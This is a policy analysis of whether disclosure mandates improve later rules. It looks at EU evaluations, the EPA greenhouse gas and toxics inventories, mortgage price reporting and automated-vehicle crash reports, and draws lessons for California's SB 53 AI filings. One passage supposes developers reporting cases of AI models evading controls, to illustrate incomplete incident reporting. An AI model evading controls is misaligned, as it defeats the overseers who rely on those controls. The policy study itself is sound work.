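Honest and complete filings can still mislead. Casper and colleagues argue that evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to measure and harms that have happened before. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the 1986 disaster. Legislators could likewise weaken a rule against a rare catastrophe after a few years with hardly any incident reports. The information behind that change would be new, mandated and traceable, but it would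 have made the rule worse, so a documented link between a disclosure and a later rule doesn't by itself show that the rule improved.

### How often European evaluations influence new proposals

The European Commission, which proposes most European Union legislation, has tried for years to use evidence about existing laws when drafting new ones. Since 2007 it has systematically evaluated how laws in force are working. Before proposing a change, it also writes an impact assessment, which predicts the effects of the available options. In principle, each evaluation should inform the next impact assessment.

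*Towards a Regulatory Cycle?* (van Golen and van Voorst, 2016) combined 309 evaluations from 2000 to 2014 with 225 impact assessments for updates to legislation from 2003 to 2014. Only 33 of the impact assessments, or about 15%, used an evaluation of the existing legislation. Only 10 of the evaluations, or about 3%, used an impact assessment to look back at earlier predictions.

Officials may often have had no evaluation to use, so the 15% figure does not mean that they ignored 85% of the evidence they had. Mastenbroek and van Voorst (2017) found that the Commission evaluates only a minority of its major regulations and directives, although it officially intends to evaluate all of them periodically. The doctoral dissertation *Ex-post legislative evaluations in the European Commission* assumes that evaluations contribute to learning only if officials commission them systematically, do them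 well and use them systematically.

Timing had the clearest effect on whether an evaluation was used. Van Golen and van Voorst had 33 cases, too few for a regression on the five explanations they wanted to test, so they looked for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. They concluded that an evaluation could be used only if the Commission completed it before launching the impact assessment, though a timely evaluation could still go unused.

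California's register of agency reports makes it easy to check whether one report was filed on time. That report contains the recommendations from the state's yearly review of which models and developers the law covers. The register lists it as the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Beside each year's due date, the entry has space for the filing date and a link to the report.

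European legislators used evaluations only slightly more than the Commission's own drafters did. Members of the European Parliament followed up 16% of a set of 220 evaluations with parliamentary questions, mostly to put a subject on the agenda and seldom to hold the Commission to account.

These counts don't explain why officials ignore a good evaluation that arrives on time. Van Voorst and Zwaan investigated this in *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission*. They chose three high-quality evaluations that the Commission had used to different degrees, studied the documents that followed each one, and conducted 19 interviews with officials, members of the European Parliament, interest groups and the consultants who had carried out the evaluations.

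The first evaluation, from 2008, covered the rules for selling seeds and made eight major recommendations. The Commission included nearly all of them in its proposal, despite objections from groups representing small seed producers. The European Parliament rejected the proposal in 2014.

The second covered cooperation between national consumer protection authorities and made seven recommendations. The Commission included five in a 2016 proposal, even though many member states opposed some of them. It dropped a plan for an observatory because of the staff required, and ignored another recommendation that it considered contradictory.

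The third recommended that the Commission consider extending animal welfare law to all animal species. Officials in the responsible department supported new legislation and prepared an early draft in 2014. The Commission's central secretariat told them to wait for the new Commission that took office in November, and later to finish carrying out the existing animal welfare strategy first, and the Commission did not propose new legislation.

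Van Voorst and Zwaan found that the Commission set an evaluation aside when its subject was a low priority and the Commission had also committed to proposing fewer laws. They had expected opposition from powerful groups to explain why evaluations go unused. One interviewee said that people at the top of the Commission almost never read such reports. Three cases from a single department cannot show how common this is, but they show that good evidence can go unused even when few powerful groups oppose it.

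The two successes look smaller when judged by the four questions. Two of the five consumer protection recommendations that the Commission adopted were longstanding priorities, so it might well have proposed them anyway. It had no strong prior view on the other three, so those are the most likely to be real improvements. The seed evaluation clearly influenced a proposal, but that proposal never became law. Counting the recommendations that officials followed would therefore exaggerate how much the evaluations improved the rules.

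AI filings are harder to use in lawmaking than these evaluations were. An evaluation examines how a law is working and may recommend amendments, while an incident report describes one event, and someone else has to work out what it means for legislation. If even finished evaluations made it into only 15% of impact assessments, raw filings could easily make it into fewer.

On the other hand, AI is a much higher political priority in California than animal welfare was for the Commission, and far fewer companies are involved. But priorities can change with a new administration, as the officials working on animal welfare discovered. Governor Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, the same month California's first report on the law's definitions is due.

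## The greenhouse gas reporting program as a precedent

Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP), which requires large industrial facilities to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them every year but does not limit them. Like SB 53, the program began with the promise that the reports would help the government make better rules later. It has run long enough to compare that promise with the rules the government has made since. In September 2025 the EPA argued that it does not need most of the data and proposed to end nearly all of the program.

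### How the program began

Congress ordered the program in the Consolidated Appropriations Act for 2008, a spending law signed on 26 December 2007. The act set aside money for a rule that would make companies report emissions "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy", with a draft due within nine months and a final rule within 18. The EPA published the final rule, *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), on 30 October 2009, about four months late, after receiving about 16,800 written comments.

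The EPA relied mainly on section 114 of the Clean Air Act for its legal authority, not on the spending act. Section 114 lets the agency make companies monitor and report emissions when it needs the information to carry out the Clean Air Act. The EPA wrote that it could have issued the rule without any instruction from Congress. Congress had funded a reporting rule but had not written the duty to report into permanent law, so a later administration could try to end the program by arguing that the data no longer served the Clean Air Act.

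The program's stated purpose was close to California's. When the EPA announced the draft rule, it wrote that the program would collect data "to inform future policy decisions". The final rule described those decisions more specifically than SB 53 does. The EPA expected emitters' reports to help it decide whether to set standards under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which covers industrial plants, and whether to bring new industries under that section. It expected fuel suppliers' reports to help it decide whether to regulate fuels. It also thought the data would help Congress, where the House of Representatives had already approved a climate bill.

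Some commenters objected that the EPA could not use section 114 to collect data on a pollutant until it had formally found the pollutant dangerous or decided to regulate it. The EPA replied that this reading would keep it from gathering critical information until after it had made the decisions that depended on that information. Supporters of disclosure-first statutes make the same argument today. The EPA also rejected a one-time survey because it needed continuing information to compare policies.

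### What facilities report and how the EPA checks it

The program converts every gas into one unit, the metric ton (tonne) of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of methane warms the planet more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, so it counts for more. If it counts as 28 tonnes, for example, a facility that emits 900 tonnes of methane a year reports 25,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The usual cut-off for reporting is 25,000 tonnes a year. The EPA compared it with cut-offs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes. The two lower cut-offs would have covered more emissions but added a disproportionate number of facilities. Most facilities emitted well above or well below 25,000 tonnes, so a slightly different cut-off would have changed little. The EPA also wanted the same cut-off for most industries because it might later consider a policy with a single cut-off for all of them.

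The rule divides reporters into source categories, such as glass production or landfills. In some categories, including cement production and petroleum refining, every facility must report, whatever its size. Facilities can leave the program after emitting less than 25,000 tonnes a year for five years in a row, or less than 15,000 tonnes a year for three.

Fossil fuel suppliers report the emissions their customers will produce by burning the fuel, because the EPA could not realistically collect reports from every small user. The program therefore counts some emissions twice, once when a supplier sells the fuel and again when a power plant burns it. The EPA accepted this because some policies, such as fuel standards, apply to suppliers, while others apply to the facilities that burn the fuel. It estimates the national total separately in a yearly inventory and never meant to calculate it by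 adding up the reports.

The EPA estimated in 2009 that the rule would cover about 85% of US emissions. The agency had postponed 11 of the categories in its draft, including oil and gas systems and underground coal mines, and later added more. *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (Jenks and Dewey, 2025) reports that the program now has 47 categories and that about 8,000 facilities and suppliers accounted for roughly 85–90% of US emissions in 2023.

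The rule specifies how to determine emissions for each category. Certain facilities that already had instruments continuously measuring the gas in their smokestacks must use them. Others can install such instruments or use the rule's formulas to calculate their emissions from data such as how much fuel they burned. Meters that measure the flow of fuel or gas must be accurate to within 5%.

Some companies asked to choose their own methods, arguing that rough figures were good enough for a program that didn't limit emissions. The EPA refused because it would not have known how reliable the figures were and could not have compared one facility with another. SB 53, by contrast, lets each developer decide how to assess risks. When one company reports more risks than another, California will therefore find it much harder to tell whether its models are riskier or it just searched more thoroughly.

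To check the reports, the EPA also considered trusting a company's own certification, requiring the company to hire an outside verifier, or checking the reports itself. It chose to require certification under penalty of law and then do its own checks. Software compares each report with the facility's earlier reports and with reports from similar facilities. Staff follow up on anything odd, and the EPA planned to audit a selection of facilities on site.

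Supporters of outside verification said it had uncovered errors in other programs. The EPA agreed that outside verification could produce accurate data, but thought it would cost companies too much and delay publication by three to six months. The agency would also have had to accredit the verifiers and screen them for conflicts of interest. These objections apply to AI audits too, although the cost matters less when only a few very large companies have to pay it.

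### Trade secrets and the category that Congress blocked

The Clean Air Act generally prohibits the EPA from keeping emissions data confidential, so a facility's total emissions are public. Companies worried more about the figures behind the totals, such as how much they produced and what materials they used, because competitors could use them. Some asked to keep those figures on site and show them only to inspectors. The EPA refused because it could not check a calculation without seeing the inputs.

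The EPA usually decides one claim at a time whether information is a trade secret. With thousands of reporters, that would have been slow and might have led to different answers for similar companies. The agency instead planned to sort the types of data in advance, through a process open to public comment. Some types would count as emissions data and become public, and the agency might classify others as confidential. It was still making such determinations in 2024, when it issued two sets of revisions to the program.

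Anyone can download the public emissions data and check a figure in a later rule against them. Nobody outside the government will be able to do that with SB 53's confidential filings.

Congress blocked reporting from one category of emitters. The 2009 rule covered manure management systems, such as those on dairy and pig farms, that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year. But the EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) notes that the agency has never collected reports from them, because Congress has forbidden it to spend money on doing so. The 2024 spending act, for example, barred the use of funds for any mandatory reporting of greenhouse gas emissions from manure.

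The manure requirement remained in the rules throughout, which shows that an industry with enough support in a legislature can stay out of a reporting program without having the requirement repealed. The EPA's national inventory still gives lawmakers an estimate of total emissions from manure, but they have no program data on which farms emit the most.

### Which later rules used the data?

The program does well on the first of the four questions, because its data were usually new to officials. According to the 2009 rule, power plants already reported their carbon dioxide under a program to control acid rain, but no mandatory federal program collected data on other greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA had national estimates and some voluntary reports, but no consistent record of how much each large facility emitted.

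In its 2025 proposal, the EPA acknowledged that it had analyzed program data while developing section 111 standards for oil and gas facilities (June 2016), municipal landfills (August 2016) and power plants that burn fossil fuels (May 2024). The admission is credible because the EPA was arguing in the same document that it does not need the data.

But the EPA did not explain there what the data contributed to any of the three. Jenks and Dewey, who defend the program, also mention these standards without naming a particular number or provision. They write that emissions data help the EPA understand the size of a problem and what an industry can reasonably achieve. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the final standards would have been different without the data. An evaluator would need a specific example, such as a size limit for landfills that the EPA changed after counting how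 many landfills fell on each side of it. Without such an example, none of the three counts as a success.

The power plant standards also show that reported data can leave a policy question unsettled. The EPA had drawn on reports about carbon capture and storage, in which a company traps carbon dioxide and injects it underground, and had assumed in some of the standards that plants could use this technology. In September 2026 the agency repealed most of the standards, saying in its fact sheet that they had relied on technology that was not available at the scale and pace required (EPA, 2026). Officials in two administrations had access to the same reports and came to opposite conclusions about what plants could do.

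The phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used mainly for cooling, is the best case for the program. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 requires the United States to cut HFC production and consumption in steps. Jenks and Dewey report that the data that producers filed with the GHGRP form the baseline for the yearly schedule and the allocations under it. The EPA also acknowledges using the data for the phase-down.

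An error in a baseline carries over to every limit calculated from it. Suppose a law limits production to 60% of a baseline. If the correct baseline is 300 million tonnes, the limit should be 180 million. If officials overestimate the baseline by 10%, the limit becomes 198 million, which is also 10% too high.

The EPA replies that it could collect HFC data under the phase-down law. That would work for current production, but a baseline describes past years, and the 2009 rule makes companies keep most of their records for only three years. A company would also have a reason to exaggerate its past production if it knew that a larger figure would get it a larger share of the production the law still allowed. Companies had less reason to exaggerate in reports they filed before the phase-down existed. The baseline was therefore probably more accurate than one the EPA could have put together afterwards.

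The reports helped officials carry out the restrictions on HFCs, but the data do not seem to have led Congress to adopt them. Jenks and Dewey connect the law's targets to an international agreement reached in 2016. The reports therefore improved a rule, which is a more modest contribution than revealing a danger that leads to a new one.

**The methane charge.** Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 2022 to charge oil and gas companies for methane they emit above certain levels. The law refers to the GHGRP by name. The charge applies only to facilities that report more than 25,000 tonnes a year under the program's oil and gas category, and the reports determine how much each facility owes.

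However, Congress borrowed the program's reporting system, which is different from learning from the reports. The 25,000-tonne cut-off matches the one the EPA chose in 2009, before any facility had reported. There is no comparable evidence that the reported figures persuaded Congress to impose a charge or set it at a particular level.

Congress also doubted that the reports were accurate enough. It ordered the EPA to revise the oil and gas category so that the charges would rest on empirical data and reflect companies' total methane emissions. The agency did so in May 2024, filling possible gaps in what companies reported and changing how they calculated their emissions. Data accurate enough for studying an industry may need similar revision before a law can use it to set charges.

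The program still made the charge easier to adopt, since Congress did not need to create a reporting system from nothing. But in July 2025 Congress postponed the charge, which will now apply only to emissions from 2034 onward.

Federal tax law uses the program in a similar way. To claim a tax credit for storing carbon dioxide underground, a company must report the amount through the GHGRP and have an EPA-approved monitoring plan. This shows that other officials come to depend on a reporting system once it exists, although the credit is not a substantive rule because nobody has to claim it.

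### The proposal to end most of the program

Data from most of the 47 categories have not led to any emissions standards. The EPA gave this as a reason on 12 September 2025, when it proposed to end reporting for 46 categories after the reports on 2024 emissions. Most oil and gas companies would also stop reporting, but would resume with their 2034 emissions, when the methane charge is due to begin.

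In a press release, the EPA (2025) said that the program was "not directly related to a potential regulation". In the proposal itself, the agency claims more narrowly that since 2011 it has not used most of the information to carry out other parts of the Clean Air Act. Given the three sets of section 111 standards, the EPA can defend only the narrower claim.

The EPA's main legal argument is that section 114 does not allow it to collect these data, because continuous reporting needs a closer connection to some purpose in the Clean Air Act. Section 114 does allow collection on a "continuous basis", and the EPA acknowledged that it was changing its interpretation. Its second argument is that it may collect the data but does not have to, and no longer considers them necessary.

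Jenks and Dewey point out that if courts accept the second argument, a future administration could restart the program, though with some years of data missing. Future administrations would have much less power to do so if courts accept the first.

The EPA also objected to the cost, which it estimated at $303 million a year for all reporting companies. Oil and gas companies account for $256 million of that, and all other categories for about $47 million. So most of the savings would come from the industry whose reports have the clearest legal use, and comparatively little from the industries for which the EPA has never written a standard.

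The EPA says that if it needs data for a rule, it can send a targeted request to the industry concerned. This is reasonable for a small industry that nobody plans to regulate. In 2024, for example, the agency added five categories that together contained fewer than 50 facilities, and it expected their reports to add little to what it already knew about national emissions. A targeted request also has to serve a known purpose, so the agency is less likely to collect data that nobody will read.

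But a request sent when a rule is already under discussion cannot show how emissions changed over the previous ten years unless companies have kept comparable records. Companies would also know that their answers could affect the rule. The EPA suggested that a national survey of manufacturers' energy use could supply some of the missing data, but conceded that the survey is less detailed and leaves out some sources. It also considered making the program voluntary, but noted that companies might submit incomplete reports that would be hard to verify.

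Jenks and Dewey reply that the EPA judged the program almost entirely by its own near-term plans. They point out that the proposal does not discuss how the data improve the national emissions inventory, or how companies use them to compare their performance with competitors'. They also expect separate reporting systems for each state and each federal program to cost industry more than a single national one.

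The EPA is right that most of the data have not led to rules, but that doesn't show the data were unsuitable for making rules. An agency that has decided not to regulate an industry has no use for the industry's reports, however good they are, and the EPA wrote in the proposal that it was not planning further standards of this kind. The program's supporters also have to explain why good data and the legal power to act on them were not enough to produce standards for most categories between the first reports and 2025, when three presidents from two parties held office.

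### Where the program stands in late 2026

The EPA had still not issued a final rule by late October 2026. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), the agency has instead postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions twice, first from March to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027. The agency said it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments and that its electronic reporting system was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the second delay on 22 October. Reports on 2026 emissions remain due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the new deadline for 2025 emissions.

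Some of the resistance has come from the companies that have to report. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) describes numerous industry comments asking the EPA to keep at least part of the program. Companies use the data to comply with foreign laws and to show that their products cause relatively low emissions. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (Otchere, 2026) reports that the oil and gas industry has been trying to save the federal system while weakening its methane reporting. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, urged the EPA to withdraw the proposal, citing investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of US energy exports.

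States have responded partly by building their own systems. New York adopted a mandatory program designed partly to protect against the loss of federal reporting. Colorado used to rely on the EPA's electronic tool but created its own forms when the tool was not ready for 2025 emissions. At least nine state programs refer to the federal rule. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities, for example, adopt the federal measurement methods without specifying a version, so the requirements could become obsolete if the EPA deletes those methods.

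Few of these defenders want the data for writing stricter federal rules. After 15 years, the program's strongest support seems to come from people who found other uses for it. SB 53 may gain similar support, since the frameworks published under it could be useful to insurers, investors and corporate customers. But if a program survives because of such users, its survival is not evidence that it improves regulation.

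### Why AI disclosures will be harder to use

A tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent means the same thing at a landfill as at an oil well, so officials can add tonnes, rank facilities by them and write a limit in the same unit. AI developers have no such unit for catastrophic risk. Computing operations are easy to count, but they measure how much work went into training a model, not how dangerous it is. A state could count critical safety incidents, but the count would depend on how carefully each company looks for them.

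Emissions also occur all the time, so officials can learn a lot about a facility from one year of reports. Because catastrophes are rare, a blank first report from California would be only weak evidence that the danger is small. If a certain kind of AI disaster happened once every five years on average, at random times, any given year would have about an 82% chance of passing without one. California can learn more from lesser incidents and from the risk summaries, if developers describe them in ways that officials can compare.

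The GHGRP has thousands of reporters, while only a few companies qualify as large frontier developers. The EPA can spot a suspicious report by comparing it with hundreds of others from the same industry. California has too few developers to do that, and it will struggle to publish totals without revealing which company had the incident. If a single developer withholds information, the state could miss a large share of what it needs to know. But a small team could read every filing in full and call each company with questions, which would be impossible with 8,000 reporters.

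The most important difference is that the EPA could already turn what it learned into binding standards under section 111, while California will usually need a new law to act on SB 53's filings. Even with that power, the EPA set such standards for only a few industries. If the GHGRP rarely led to rules when one agency controlled the whole process, SB 53 is unlikely to do better unless AI gets much more political attention than most of those industries did.

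The EPA's power is less secure than it looked in 2009. In February 2026 the agency repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, as National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026) explains. This effectively ended its regulation of greenhouse gases from vehicles. In September it proposed to repeal all remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants. Because section 114 allows the EPA to collect data only for the purposes of the Clean Air Act, cutting back regulation also weakens the legal case for reporting.

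SB 53's reporting duties are safer in this respect because they are written into the statute and do not depend on any plan to regulate. Cal OES cannot end them by reinterpreting its own powers, and only the Legislature can repeal them. The Legislature could also leave them in place but refuse to fund anyone to read the reports, much as Congress withheld funds for the reporting of greenhouse gas emissions from manure.

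## Other reporting programs that preceded substantive rules

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), an older EPA reporting program, influenced Congress much faster than the GHGRP did. In 1989 the EPA published the first TRI, a national record of the toxic chemicals that factories released, and in 1990 Congress rewrote the federal law on toxic air pollution. Mortgage lenders also reported on expensive loans shortly before the Federal Reserve adopted a major rule in 2008. A 2021 federal order required crash reports for automated vehicles, but these reports have a much weaker connection to later rules.

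As with the GHGRP, the question in each case is whether the reports gave rule-writers new information that changed what they wrote.

### Toxic emissions and the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments

In December 1984, a tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, burst and released more than 30 metric tons of toxic gas, killing nearly 3,000 people (Poje, Dean and Burke, *Danger Downwind*, 1989). Two years later, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Section 313 of the act created the Toxics Release Inventory by requiring manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees to report how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land.

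A factory that used more than 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year had to report it. For chemicals the factory made, imported or processed, the threshold was 75,000 pounds for 1987 and fell to 25,000 pounds by 1989. Congress compiled the list of 308 chemicals and 20 groups of chemicals from lists that New Jersey and Maryland already used.

The Toxic Release Inventory was meant mainly to help citizens and regulators, not to improve legislation. In *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, Peach (1991) testified to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. He said Congress had wanted citizens to use the data to press companies to control emissions, and regulators to use them to measure whether environmental programs were working.

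At the time, federal law did little about toxic air pollution. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act had required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set standards for them. By 1990 the agency had listed eight and regulated some sources of seven. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Chapter 7. Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, give two main reasons for this. Many observers thought that these emissions mostly affected workers, whom another agency already protected. The act also required an "ample margin of safety", which some environmental groups read as a ban on emitting anything that causes cancer, because the EPA had not identified a safe level of exposure. Such a ban would have put many major industries out of business.

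The inventory made it hard to keep believing that the problem was small. Factories reported releasing about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987, including more than 100 million pounds each of ten chemicals. Of the seven substances that the EPA regulated, only benzene was among the 25 released in the largest amounts. The National Wildlife Federation published these figures in *Danger Downwind* on 22 March 1989, four weeks after the date on the EPA summary it used, and called for a new law covering all the important pollutants.

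Garrett and Winner, citing a 1989 Senate committee report, write that the inventory first made the actual extent of the emissions public and increased public pressure to regulate them. Peach testified that sponsors of the 1990 amendments used the data "to successfully show the need to regulate more air pollutants". EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* also cites the 2.7 billion pounds as evidence that the problem was widespread.

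This is unusually good evidence that a reporting program influenced a law. The total was new and came from the mandate, and Congress's auditors connected it to the amendments within a year of their passage. The auditors had no obvious reason to flatter the EPA, and Peach's testimony was otherwise quite critical of how the agency ran the program.

### What the inventory did not settle

A provision that the reports shaped is harder to find. The 1990 law listed 189 pollutants and based the first round of standards on what technology could achieve, which largely avoided the dispute over safe levels. In most industries, existing plants had to control their emissions at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%. The EPA had to issue standards for at least 40 categories of pollution sources within two years and for the rest within ten. It then had to consider whether the remaining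 risk required stricter limits.

The EPA could not determine from totals in pounds what the best 12% of plants achieved, because a small plant with poor equipment can release less than a large plant with excellent equipment. The change to technology-based standards was a response to a legal problem that the courts and the EPA were already struggling with before the inventory came out.

Two other provisions are more closely connected to the reporting law. One let plants take six extra years to meet the standards if they first cut their emissions by 90% from 1987 levels. That was the first year the inventory covered, but Congress could have chosen it simply because it was recent. The other provision told the EPA to base its first list of chemicals that posed accident risks on a list published under the 1986 act. Officials had drawn up that earlier list without using factories' reports.

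Congress also did not set its priorities by quantity alone, since it put air emissions ahead of underground wells. When the EPA released the data, it reported that companies had injected 3.2 billion pounds of chemicals into wells, more than they released into the air. It added that federal or state rules already covered much of the total.

Weight is also a poor measure of danger, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. The EPA's summary of the 1990 law gives two estimates of cancer deaths from the air emissions, 1,000 to 3,000 a year and 300 to 1,500 a year. In February 1987, more than a year before the first inventory reports were due, an EPA study had already estimated that 20 air pollutants caused over 2,000 cancer cases a year.

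The reports therefore seem to have helped persuade Congress to act and to cover many more pollutants, but to have had little effect on what plants were required to do. In Weiss's terms, Congress used the reports more conceptually and tactically than instrumentally. To learn whether the inventory made the list of 189 pollutants longer, an evaluator would have to compare that list with those in any air toxics bills written before February 1989.

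Congress also regulated sources that the inventory left out, so lawmakers clearly had other information. The 1990 law covers small businesses such as dry cleaners, which did not have to report. It also covers coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. They emit a substance that the EPA had already listed as a hazardous air pollutant, but the inventory omitted it.

### How poor data could still be useful

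The inventory influenced Congress even though its data were incomplete. About 30,000 facilities were supposed to report, and the GAO found that at least 10,000 did not. It estimated that at least 36% failed to report for 1988, and some states estimated their own nonreporting rates at well over 50%. By March 1990, the EPA's regional offices had identified only 403 of the nonreporting facilities and resolved 68 cases against them.

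The EPA knew little about the quality of the reports it did receive. Its regional offices had reviewed the data at 27 of more than 19,000 facilities. They found missing chemicals and estimates that were too high or too low. Some companies made honest mistakes, for example because they knew a chemical by its trade name and did not recognize it on the list.

These faults mattered less than one might expect because the biggest, missing reports, made the total too small. Someone who knew that a third of the factories were missing could still conclude that industry was releasing billions of pounds a year. The total was enough to refute the belief that toxic emissions were a minor problem, but it would have been a very poor basis for setting a particular factory's limit.

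AI incident reports could be useful in the same limited way. If developers report 30 cases of models evading controls, and a few spot checks suggest that the reports are genuine, lawmakers can be fairly confident that there were about 30 or more. If developers report no cases, lawmakers can't conclude that there were none, because reporting may be incomplete.

### Effects in the states and on companies

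Peach testified that Massachusetts and Oregon had used the inventory to pass stricter laws on toxic chemicals, which went further than Congress in some respects. Massachusetts set a goal of halving its toxic waste by 1997. Oregon required every company that filed inventory reports to set goals for reducing pollution, generally by September 1991.

Oregon's law is clearly linked to the program, since the duty to report determined which companies had to set goals. But this resembles the federal methane charge, where Congress borrowed a reporting system without necessarily learning much from the reports. Peach did not identify a figure that changed the text of either state's law.

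Some companies acted before any rule required them to. Monsanto announced that it would cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by 1992. The EPA and industry also used the inventory to plan cuts in emissions of 17 high-risk chemicals, with goals of 33% by 1992 and at least 50% by 1995. These goals don't show how much pollution fell, but an evaluator who looked only at later laws would miss these voluntary plans.

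Public access mattered because environmental groups used the inventory extensively, although few members of the public looked at the data themselves. Individual citizens made up only 8% of users of the inventory's online database in its first 15 months. In three counties with high emissions, more than half of the residents the GAO polled did not know the data were available. The National Wildlife Federation, however, had used the first year's data to start a national debate within weeks. Outside groups will not be able to do the same with SB 53's confidential filings.

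### Mortgage prices and the 2008 lending rule

Mortgage reporting came much closer to supplying the numbers used in a rule. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires lenders to report data about their home loans. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the act's regulations, later required lenders to report price information too, and those data go back to 2004.

Lenders had to compare each loan's annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest and certain fees, with the yield on a US Treasury security of the same length. They reported the difference if it was at least 3 percentage points for a first mortgage or 5 points for a second one. The Board had chosen these cut-offs to capture subprime loans, which lenders make to people they consider high credit risks, and exclude prime loans.

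In January 2008, as defaults rose, the Board proposed restrictions on "higher-priced" mortgages and defined them with the same cut-offs of 3 and 5 points. The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (2008), the final rule issued that July, prohibited lenders from making these loans without regard to the borrower's ability to repay and required them to verify the income and assets they relied on. It also restricted penalties for early repayment and required escrow accounts for taxes and insurance.

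The proposed definition would have used a reporting threshold, almost unchanged, to decide which loans to regulate. In the final definition, the Board replaced Treasury yields with the average rate that lenders offered to low-risk borrowers, which it took from a weekly survey by the mortgage company Freddie Mac. A first mortgage would count as higher-priced if its APR was at least 1.5 percentage points above that average, and a second mortgage if it was at least 3.5 points above.

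The Board made the change because the gap between mortgage rates and Treasury yields kept changing. It averaged about 1.7 points in 2007 and about 2.2 points in the first half of 2008. A loan priced 1.2 points above the usual mortgage rate would have been 2.9 points above the Treasury yield in 2007, just under the proposed cut-off. In early 2008 an identical loan would have been 3.4 points above the yield and would have counted as higher-priced, although the borrower was no riskier. Under the final definition, both loans fall below the 1.5-point cut-off.

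### Where the numbers came from

The Board tested its new cut-off for first mortgages mainly on data that the law had not required lenders to report. HMDA reports included the prices of expensive loans but very little about credit risk. A commercial database described the risk of subprime and near-prime loans but lacked their APRs, so the Board estimated those with formulas from another private database, which covered eight subprime lenders. It used a third private database to check that the rule would capture few prime loans. For second mortgages, the data were "very limited", and the Board kept the 2-point difference from its proposal.

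Mandated reports therefore supplied the threshold in the proposal, which the Board then rejected, but not the threshold in the 2008 rule.

The reports also gave the Board a few years' experience with a Treasury-based cut-off before anyone had to comply with one. In 2005 and 2006 the cut-off captured 25% and 28% of first mortgages, while an industry source estimated that 20% of all mortgages were subprime. The Board thought the difference consisted of near-prime loans, which it was willing to cover. But in 2004 the cut-off captured only 11%, against an industry estimate of 19%, partly because of an unusual pattern in Treasury yields. The Board also cited an earlier analysis of the 2005 HMDA data when it explained why matching loans to Treasury securities could distort coverage.

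The reports also supported the decision to leave prime loans out of the rule. According to HMDA data from 2005 and 2006, banks and similar institutions or their affiliates made more than three-quarters of prime first mortgages on owner-occupied homes. Federal agencies already supervised these institutions, so the Board believed it could address problems in the prime market through guidance, which is more flexible than regulation. The Board cited the figure in a footnote to that argument, the clearest traceable use of the reports in the mortgage case.

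Lenders supplied much of the remaining evidence once they had a specific proposal to criticize. A trade association wrote that some of its members found the proposal would cover up to a third of the prime loans they made between November 2007 and January 2008. A major lender calculated that the proposal would have covered 8–10% of its portfolio in 2006 and 2007, about twice the share it had to report under HMDA. These companies wanted a narrower rule, so they had a reason to choose months and examples that made the proposal look too broad. But their main complaint about Treasury yields was correct, and a consumer group also urged the Board to use a mortgage rate instead.

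A proposed substantive rule can itself bring out information, because companies that would rather stay silent have to explain what is wrong with it. This complicates the case for disclosure-first statutes, since legislators and agencies can get some of the benefits of disclosure by publishing a draft rule and asking for evidence against it.

In October 2008 the Federal Reserve Board (2008) changed the HMDA reporting threshold to match its new lending rule. Anyone who compared the two regulations without checking their dates could easily and wrongly conclude that the lending rule had copied its final numbers from the reporting rule.

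### What mortgage reports missed

The 2008 rule came late, and most of its protections did not take effect until October 2009. By one estimate, subprime loans had grown from about 9% of new mortgages in 2001 to 20% in 2005. By May 2008, borrowers were at least 90 days behind on about 18% of subprime mortgages, more than three times the mid-2005 rate. Lenders began over 550,000 foreclosures in the first three months of 2008.

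The Board attributed the rise in missed payments largely to weaker house prices and looser lending standards. HMDA reports contained little about credit risk, so they were better suited to finding expensive loans than careless ones. Regulators could not have learned from the price data how many lenders had stopped checking whether borrowers could pay. A reporting program can produce years of accurate, comparable data and still fail to reveal the main danger if it omits the most important fact.

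Even with excellent data about the past, the Board could not have known how lenders would respond. It expected some to stay well below the cut-off to be safe and others to move part of the price into fees excluded from the APR. It could not tell which effect would be larger, so it chose to cover somewhat more than the subprime market.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can set safety standards for new cars, investigate defects and order recalls. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 requires certain companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves, or Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. The order applies only to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named and served with it, as Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting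 Review* explains.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that NHTSA had proposed several rules related to automated vehicle technologies and finalized one. The crash reports may not have led to these rules, since NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes a different purpose for the reports. The agency uses them to respond to crashes that raise safety concerns, and it has investigated and recalled vehicles with these technologies.

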